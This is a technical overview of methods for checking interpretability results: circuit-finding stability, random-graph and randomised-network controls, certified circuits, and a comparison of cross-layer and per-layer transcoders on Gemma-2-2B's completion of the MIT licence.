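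When the circuits are only lists of edges, one intervention is often not enough. For the OR gate, ACDC can return a circuit through A1 or one through A2. Treat each as a claim to be the whole mechanism, and corrupt the components in the intact network:

| Corrupted | Prediction of the A1 circuit | Prediction of the A2 circuit | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
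| A1 and A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who corrupted only A1 or only A2 would pick the circuit containing the other component. Together, the three results show that both circuits are incomplete and that the network can use either component.

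## What can be checked when the truth is unknown?

An intervention can distinguish two circuits only if someone designs it for that pair, and the usual faithfulness scores sometimes rank the worse circuit higher. Researchers can also test the method that produced the circuits by checking whether it finds a circuit where none should exist, whether it gives the same result when rerun, and whether its results contradict each other. A method that fails one of these checks is hard to trust, although one that passes them all can still be wrong.

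### Random graphs as a control

A negative control is a comparison with a treatment that can't work. To test a fertiliser, a grower treats one plot and leaves another untreated. If both do equally well, the fertiliser did nothing. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, notes that causal discovery researchers usually compare a new algorithm only with older ones, so they can't tell if none of the algorithms works.

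Petersen's control is a random graph with as many edges as the algorithm returned. Suppose the true graph joins 8 of the 10 possible pairs among five variables, and an algorithm returns 7 edges, 6 of them correct. Its precision is 6/7 = 0.86 and its recall is 6/8 = 0.75, which seems respectable. But when Petersen drew 1,000 random graphs with 7 edges, these were the median scores. Ignoring the direction of the edges, the average scores for guessing are:

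expected precision = edges in the true graph / possible edges = 8/10 = 0.80

expected recall = edges in the guess / possible edges = 7/10 = 0.70

Joining every pair does even better, with an F1 of 0.89, and requires no data at all.

The control can also change a ranking. Petersen ran several algorithms on the 11-protein dataset, using a 20-edge version of the accepted network. The last column gives the p-value for a test of whether each algorithm beat random graphs.

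| Algorithm | Edges returned | SHD | Average SHD of random graphs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 0.050 |
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.001 |
| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 0.114 |

NOTEARS has the lowest SHD, but PC's result is much less likely to occur by chance. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) also compares a new algorithm with random graphs, and the algorithm did clearly better than they did on simulated data.

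This control needs a reference graph, and when nobody knows the truth, an expert's graph may have to serve as the reference. In a study of 22 variables about the health of Danish men, an algorithm produced one graph and two experts produced another, each with 30 edges. The graphs shared 10 edges, while placing edges at random among the 231 possible pairs would give 30 × 30 / 231 = 3.9 shared edges on average. Chance would produce 10 or more only 0.2% of the time, so the algorithm did far better than guessing, even though it missed two-thirds of the experts' edges.

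Petersen also describes a test by Eulig and colleagues that needs no reference graph. It checks whether the independences that a graph implies fit the data better than those implied by the same graph with its variables shuffled. Most algorithms use independences to build the graph, so a fair test needs data that the algorithm didn't use. Even then, beating a random graph is a low bar, as sortnregress showed.

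### Looking for a mechanism that isn't there

The closest equivalent for circuits is a random set of edges of the same size, which Mahale used. A researcher can also run the whole analysis on a model or task where there should be nothing to find.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the scans found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were random. Some of its activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this with some success.

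The correlations came from testing many activations without correcting for the number of tests. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. This success shows that the information is present, but not that the network computes the sentiment.

The paper recommends comparing every result with the same analysis of a randomised network. This is awkward for circuits because an untrained model can't do a task like IOI, so it has no behaviour to explain. But a search with enough freedom can create a behaviour by choosing what to remove. Earlier researchers had made randomly weighted networks perform well on vision tasks just by masking parts of them. A more direct control is to run the search on a trained model, using a task that the model doesn't do.

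### A circuit for a nonsense task

In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights were nonzero. When they pruned these models for a single task, they got small circuits that were fairly easy to understand. A researcher who repeated the work largely confirmed this. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same loss, and in the third, two of them did. The researcher then tested whether the circuits described what the original models were doing.

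One task was to continue a sentence about a man or a woman with "he" or "she". In the control, the correct answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, but it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit. The model represents whether a name is male or female, so the nonsense circuit probably connects that real signal to the wrong words. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model performs the task that way, or at all.

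The circuits for the real tasks had problems too. One attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name in the original model, but equally to every word in the pruned model. The pruned model still worked because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names, so the other words contributed almost nothing. The original model couldn't have used this shortcut because its other value nodes were active.

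Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and original models. One responded negatively to women's names in the pruned model and positively to men's names in the original. Another detected questions only in the pruned model, so a label based on that model would have been wrong for the original.

The most serious test used a simplified version of IOI. In prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the answer is "him", because it refers to the first person. The pruning data included only pairs of a man and a woman, so two rules fit it equally well:

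- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

When a prompt mentions two men or two women, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The original model got 81% of these prompts right, so it can't have relied on that rule. The researcher ran pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs whose circuits reproduced the model's answers well on the pruning data. Many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on the same-gender prompts.

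Part of the cause may be layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before the final output. Pruning makes those activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. Holding the scale at its original values made the circuits much larger. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

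The study used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but the researcher suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The results are evidence against this pruning procedure, not against training models with sparse weights. They also show why other researchers should report a nonsense task alongside the real one. If the search finds circuits that are about equally small and accurate for both, its results don't distinguish the real task from the nonsense one.

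### Running the search again

The next check is to repeat the analysis on slightly different data. In causal discovery, researchers commonly do this with the bootstrap. They draw rows from the dataset at random, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original. They then run the algorithm on many such datasets and count how often each edge appears. An edge that appears in half of the runs depends heavily on which rows were sampled.

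For circuits, the rows are prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) traced the variation in EAP-IG and related methods to several causes. They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small individually on IOI prompts, which gives exact effects. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average effect. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

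Averaging over more prompts reduces the problem:

relative error of the average = (standard deviation / average) / √(number of prompts)

With 100 prompts, a ratio of 0.5 gives an error of 5%, and a ratio of 1 gives 10%. An error of that size won't remove a strong edge, but it can easily move a borderline edge's score across the cut-off, which changes the circuit the search returns.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of three models and three tasks. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out one task, so it isn't fully comparable with the other two. Chen and colleagues found that EAP's IOI circuit changed when they varied only the names in the prompts.

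The method's settings mattered too, but many of the circuits in this comparison didn't work. For IOI in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all of which disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between failed circuits are weak evidence about whether good ones are stable.

The results for completing a year are more informative, because six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Two of those six had 28 and 10 edges and shared only 3, an overlap of 0.09. Given their sizes, the overlap could have been as high as 0.36. Both came from EAP-IG, but with different ways of combining the scores and different replacement values.

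Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap under the bootstrap and show how the circuit changes with the settings and the type of intervention. They measured exact effects for only one model and task. Their overlap score also counts weak edges as much as strong ones, so it could be low even if the circuit's core is stable and only minor edges change.

An unstable circuit also doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism is unstable. In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits with different edges largely worked on each other's inputs. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own inputs, so it would probably have detected any large specialisation.

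### A circuit with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated runs into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any circuit-finding method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, such as 0.6, and run the method on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Keep a component if its true rate of inclusion is almost certainly above a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Rule it out if its rate of exclusion is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

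According to their theorem, each decision to keep or rule out a component stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, after up to r changes to the dataset. A change can add, remove or replace one example. The number of changes is:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

A changed example can affect a run only if that run keeps it. The chance that a run deletes all r changed examples is pʳ, so the changes can lower a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A rate that starts above τ therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

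With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a single changed example. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the data.

The formula guarantees only that a component won't switch from in the circuit to out of it, which is slightly less than the theorem states. Suppose a component appears in every run, and someone adds an image that makes the method drop that component. About 40% of runs include the new image, so the component now appears in only 60%. That is a majority but below 95%, so the procedure would abstain.

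Leaving out unstable components made the circuits smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. Anani and colleagues chose the best p and τ for each language task, which favours their method somewhat.

Their results on images are more striking but harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit is for one type of object, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on photographs of that object. A crocodile circuit that called everything a crocodile would score 100%. To rule this out, the test would also need photographs of other things. Even if the circuits recognise crocodiles, they don't explain why the full model usually fails on those photographs.

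### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Anani and colleagues say that their guarantee applies only to a particular dataset and kind of change to it. It doesn't cover the choice of units, the type of ablation or the accuracy of the underlying method. A method that returned the same ten edges regardless of the prompts would pass with any value of r.

Real methods can fail in the same way. If ACDC always tests A1 first in the OR gate, it removes A1 on every subset of the data. The procedure would then certify that A1 is outside the circuit, although the network can use it.

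The same thing happens in causal discovery. When rain's effects on growth through moisture and sunlight cancel, the PC algorithm deletes a real edge, and will usually delete it again on new data. PC also tends to return too few edges. When Petersen simulated graphs with 10 variables and 30 edges, PC never returned more than 19.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure: the estimate is noisy, no available explanation fits well, several explanations fit equally well, or the researcher measured something other than what they claim to have measured. The bootstrap mainly detects noisy estimates.

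A circuit can also be stable because it is too general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components were consistent, but ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. The circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

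### Looking for contradictions

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024) propose changing the variables instead of the data. They run a causal discovery algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and check whether the resulting graphs could all be parts of one larger graph. The graphs will be compatible in this way if the algorithm's assumptions hold and it has enough data.

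Their main example translates easily to the fields. Rain's two effects on growth cancel, and a researcher has also measured fertiliser, which affects growth but has nothing to do with moisture. They run PC twice:

| Variables | Graph from PC |
|---|---|
| Fertiliser, moisture, growth | fertiliser → growth ← moisture |
| Rain, moisture, growth | rain → moisture ← growth |

Moisture causes growth in the first graph, and growth causes moisture in the second. The graphs can't both be right, so the researcher knows something is wrong without knowing the true graph or running an experiment. The bootstrap would miss this because the correlation between rain and growth really is zero, so resampling would keep producing both graphs.

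Faller and colleagues also turned this into a score that measures what share of an algorithm's results about pairs of variables conflict. They tested it on RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, using 100 simulated datasets. Graphs with more contradictions tended to be further from the true graph (correlation 0.52 after adjusting for the true graph's density). When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they picked the better one for 68% of datasets and the worse one for 28%.

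A contradiction doesn't show which graph is wrong, and the graph for the full set of variables could be right. Consistency also proves little by itself. Faller and colleagues describe a useless algorithm that orders the variables by a simple rule, connects every pair and adds a possible hidden cause to each. Its graphs never contradict each other because they never specify the size of any effect. Faller and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that a good score means a good graph, or specify how many contradictions are too many.

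A later paper, *Cross validating causal discovery via leave one variable out*, adds a baseline for deciding when to reject an algorithm's output. But Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) say in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* that none of these consistency checks directly gives a valid statistical test.

One proposed test relies on the principle that mildly unusual events rarely cause extremely unusual ones. Suppose X causes Y in a graph, and a fault that began at X pushed X into the most extreme 10% of its values and Y into the most extreme 0.01%. If the graph is right, a jump that large has a probability of roughly 0.0001 / 0.1, or one in 1,000. A single fault can therefore be enough to reject a graph if researchers know where the fault began or can narrow down the possible places.

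### A sketch for circuits

Nobody seems to have applied self-compatibility to circuits. It might work as follows, but this is only a sketch of an untested idea:

1. Run a method such as ACDC on the full computational graph.
2. Choose some components to hide. They keep running normally on the clean input, but the search can't remove their edges. Run the method again with the same prompts and threshold.
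3. Repeat this with other hidden components, and compare the decisions about edges that were available in more than one run.
4. Where the decisions conflict, ablate the edge in the intact model, both alone and together with edges from the components that were hidden.

In the OR gate, ACDC tests A1 first on the full graph, removes it and keeps A2. If the researcher hides A1 from ACDC, A1 keeps running, so cutting A2 has no effect and ACDC removes A2. The two runs disagree about A2, although each run would give the same answer on every prompt. The ablations in step 4 would show that either A1 or A2 is enough on its own.

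In causal discovery, such contradictions can be about the direction of an arrow. In a neural network the directions are already known, so the runs can differ only on whether an edge matters. Whether it matters may depend on which other parts of the network are running, so even a good method would produce some disagreements. Researchers could measure how many to expect by running the test on models whose circuits are known. They would also have to account for circuit size, because a method that kept every edge would never produce a contradiction.

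## How far can a real dispute between two methods be settled?

The MIT licence is a short legal text that sets out what people may do with a piece of free software. Given the licence up to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Google's language model Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell" as the next word. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) traces this prediction with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and the two methods give very different explanations.

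In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features at the word "or" together raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. The first group gets its input from features that recognise "and/or", features that recognise software licences, and a few direct links from the licence's exact words. The researchers interpret this as general grammar plus a small memorised correction.

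The cross-layer graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list, but both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify individual tokens or fire on everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. According to this graph, the model recognises the licence and looks up the next word.

### A network with a known second step

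To see whether a cross-layer transcoder can miss a step that really exists, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

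The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, so both XORs are true. Then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = 1, while f and g are 0. The second layer gives i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If d changes to −1, the second XOR becomes false, h falls to 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but never activated a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer did all the work. A simplified version of one of them is:

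F = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

F is 4 − 3 = 1 on the input above and 0 on the other 15. When it fires, it writes e = 1 and h = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 to the second layer's output. Four features of this kind cover the four inputs that make the whole expression true. Each of the other four features detects that one of the XORs is false and cancels values that don't belong. The transcoder therefore replaces a two-step calculation with a lookup table.

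Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network found the second step. The second-layer transcoder could have used a, b, c and d, which are still in the residual stream, but it read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

The two accounts predict different results if the connection between the layers is blocked, so that e, f, g and h no longer reach the second neuron. In the real network, i falls to ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, but in the cross-layer transcoder F still writes i = 1. The cross-layer account is therefore wrong about this intervention.

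### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

In Ameisen and colleagues' training method, the sparsity penalty on an active feature depends on the size of its output weights. The feature has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the penalty uses the length of these vectors joined together, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If each vector has length 1, the joined length is 1 for one layer, √2 (about 1.41) for two layers, and only about 3.16 for ten.

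The tanh function makes extra decoders cheaper still. Suppose λ = 1 and c × activation = 2, so that the penalty is tanh(2 × joined length):

| How the transcoder writes to the layers | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature writes to one layer | tanh(2) = 0.964 |
| One feature writes to two layers | tanh(2.83) = 0.993 |
| Two features each write to one layer | 2 × tanh(2) = 1.928 |

Writing to a second layer from an existing feature adds 0.029, while activating a second feature adds 0.964. Some transcoders instead use a TopK rule, which limits the number of active features and puts no penalty on extra decoders.

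This advantage can persist in a deeper network. A shallow imitation usually needs many more features there, but the penalty applies only to features that are active on the current input, so a lookup table with thousands of entries can incur a small penalty if only a few of them are active at a time.

A 16-input network is easy to represent with a lookup table, but the researchers acknowledge that this shortcut may be impossible for most of what a language model does. A widely copied legal text is closer to the easy case, since the same words appear in the same order each time.

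A long-range feature may not be a shortcut, since a feature that represents one persistent signal can look the same as one that skips several steps.

### What happens in language models

The researchers next looked for signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 small. They trained both kinds of transcoder on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active in each. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. They had trained all the per-layer transcoders together on a summed loss, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

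We would expect this pattern from the penalty, but an accurate cross-layer transcoder could also show some of it, because it can represent a persistent signal just once, in the layer where the signal starts.

In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to each attribution graph by adding up the positive edges leaving that layer's features. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily with depth. With cross-layer transcoders, nearly all of it came from the first two of the model's 26 layers. The prompts included memorised passages, sentences written for the experiment and ordinary text from the internet. There were 60 prompts according to the main text, but 45 according to a figure caption.

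It is hard to believe that the first two layers almost entirely determine the next word, but the measure exaggerates the difference. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, an edge from a cross-layer feature includes everything the feature writes to later layers, so an effect that occurs in layer 20 can count towards layer 0. The transcoders also came from different teams. Hanna and Piotrowski released the cross-layer one, which has about 98,000 features per layer, in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, while the per-layer ones came from Google's Gemma Scope collection. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled.

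The most direct evidence about the MIT licence comes from a test of the verb features that the cross-layer graph lacks. The researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features missed nearly half of the lists, but they fired where expected in the other 11 and in none of the controls. They are therefore not just part of a memory of the licence.

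The researchers then steered the model by changing the features' strength while it ran. When they steered against the verb features, Gemma continued the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". They also wrote a fictional licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active there, and steering moved the model's predictions towards words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

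This shows that the features' directions affect the tense of the next word in the real model. It is weaker evidence about how the model arrives at "sell". The researchers steered two features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, which is the last layer. Since the features promote present-tense verbs, pushing against them so close to the output would probably make other forms more likely, however the model had chosen the tense. The responses to other lists are better evidence that the cross-layer graph omits something general.

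### Could the cross-layer account be right?

The researchers accept that Gemma may really have memorised the licence as a shallow lookup table, and that the intermediate steps found with per-layer transcoders may be artefacts. The Boolean network shows that cross-layer transcoders sometimes skip steps, but nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so we can't conclude that they did so here.

One commenter suggested testing the Boolean transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. The simplified version shows why this could work. Suppose a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. The real network has e = 2, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The lookup table gives i = 0, because a − b is 3, c − d is 0 and 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so none of its four features fires.

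Lange, one of the researchers, replied that similar tests might be possible in real language models. Someone could replace Gemma's MLPs with each kind of transcoder and see which still predicts a present-tense verb in the fictional licence. A pure lookup table should do poorly on text it wasn't built from. But even perfect agreement on new inputs wouldn't prove that the mechanisms match. As Lange points out, a model can multiply by repeated addition or by the method children learn at school and get the same answers.

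Lange also mentions that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest cases for a lookup table, and that the group can't yet explain why. This is another reason to be cautious about the cross-layer graph for the licence.

When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in real models, the effects broadly matched their cross-layer graphs, with some deviations. But such experiments mainly test the features and connections already in a graph, so they can easily miss a step for which the transcoder has no feature.

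### Per-layer transcoders can invent mechanisms too

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which a transcoder for a single layer learns the wrong mechanism. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are lists of random numbers between −1 and 1, with some set to zero. On these, a transcoder learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each number.

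Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical. In this repeated input, p, the first three numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and writes the whole of p to the output:

contribution = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The layer itself treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model hasn't. The sparsity penalty again rewards this, because one feature can replace the three that would otherwise handle p. Olah found that the effect depends on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

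A small change to the input reveals the mistake. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, so that the feature gives the right answer on p, and lower the first number from 1 to 0.9. The first three outputs are then:

| | Output for p | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Real layer | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Memorised feature | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers, the real layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each input affects only its own output. The memorised feature's Jacobian has 1s everywhere. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

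‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the extra loss is 6. Computing the full tables for a large model would take a lot of computation, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to random small changes is enough on average. In the toy model, the extra loss removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

Olah presents the result as preliminary. A transcoder might artificially match the layer's Jacobian by adding barely active features with steep responses, which would change its own Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a layer stores several features in overlapping sets of neurons, its Jacobian will include side effects that a clean description should leave out.

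Larger models show related problems. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that transcoders represented addition with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", although other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. In an 18-layer model, the transcoders' Jacobians also seemed to match the real layer's less closely as the transcoders grew.

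Per-layer transcoders are therefore not a reliable standard for checking other methods, but their known mistakes cast doubt on only part of the per-layer account of the licence. Olah's transcoder and the ones for addition replaced a general rule with special cases. The MIT licence is a frequently repeated text, so this kind of error could explain the memorised correction in the per-layer graph. It wouldn't explain the graph's features for verb lists in general. If those features are wrong, they would have to come from a different error, such as the transcoder adding a general feature where the model has only a specific memory.

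### Breaking the hand-off in Gemma

The deciding test is the one that worked on the Boolean network. Researchers would block the hand-off between an earlier step and a later one while leaving everything else in Gemma intact. They haven't yet specified the details for the licence, but one version could go as follows:

1. Run Gemma on the licence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a version with "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or" and save what the late MLPs receive along the directions that the verb features read.
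3. Run the original licence again and put those values into the late MLPs' inputs. Leave the original signal in place for every other part of the model.
4. Repeat the experiment on the fictional licence, and also with random directions that change the inputs by the same amount.

In the per-layer account, the late MLPs use the verb signal to choose the tense. In the cross-layer account, early features determine what those MLPs write, so changing the verb signal in their inputs shouldn't change their output.

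| Text | Prediction if the verb features are a real step | Prediction if the model looks up the licence |
|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | "Sell" loses probability, mainly to "selling" | "Sell" stays about as likely |
| Fictional licence | Present-tense verbs lose probability | Probably the same, since there is nothing to look up |

The fictional licence is a check on the experiment. If blocking the signal changes the tense in neither licence, the researchers have probably blocked the wrong thing. If it changes the tense only in the fictional licence, that would be good evidence for a lookup table, although another part of the model might have compensated in the MIT licence. If it changes the tense in both, the cross-layer graph is missing a real step. The memorised correction in the per-layer graph would still need its own test, because the verb features could be real even if the correction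 isn't.

### Has anyone run it?

Nobody seems to have published this test for the licence. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary and doesn't mention a hand-off test. Lange said the group was working on more case studies.

Others have worked on training instead. The researchers behind the licence case proposed penalising each decoder vector separately, so that writing to ten layers would carry about the same penalty as using ten features. Hansen tried a version of this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how activity was spread across layers. This may be because of the tanh function. If the separate lengths are added up inside it, the penalty for writing to two layers in the earlier example is tanh(4) = 0.999, only 0.035 more than for writing to one.

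In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders on larger models. They kept the training recommendations from Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and added a TopK option. Their transcoders had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence from input to output passed only through features and not through error nodes. A high score doesn't rule out skipped steps. The transcoder for the Boolean network skips steps but would still score a perfect 1, since it makes no errors.

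*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. One had a total of 360 active features per token, which training divided among the layers. The other had to use ten in every layer.

| | Ten features in every layer | Free to divide the total |
|---|---|---|
| Active features in layer 3 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Active features in layer 16 | 10 | 14.4 |
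| Active features in the last layer | 10 | 0.9 |
| Variance left unexplained | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |

Early layers got more features than their difficulty seemed to justify, which Zhuo and colleagues link to how easily features can write to later layers. But the layer with the most features was in the middle of the model, so the bias towards early layers was much milder than in GPT-2 small. The last layers lost most of their features, yet the replacement score rose. That could mean the lost features were unnecessary, or that earlier features had taken over steps that belong in the last layers.

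Shabalin and Piotrowski studied features in two public cross-layer transcoders, including one for Gemma-2-2B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the layer where it read its input, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the idea that long-range features are less faithful, but a feature that correctly combines neurons from several layers might also not resemble any one of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary and did not test how well the transcoders predict the effects of interventions.

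Zhuo and colleagues' two transcoders would be useful for a hand-off test because they differ mainly in whether the late layers must keep their features. If the version with ten features in every layer predicts the effects of blocking a step much better, losing late features is part of the problem. If both versions miss the same steps, the more likely cause is that both let features write to all later layers.
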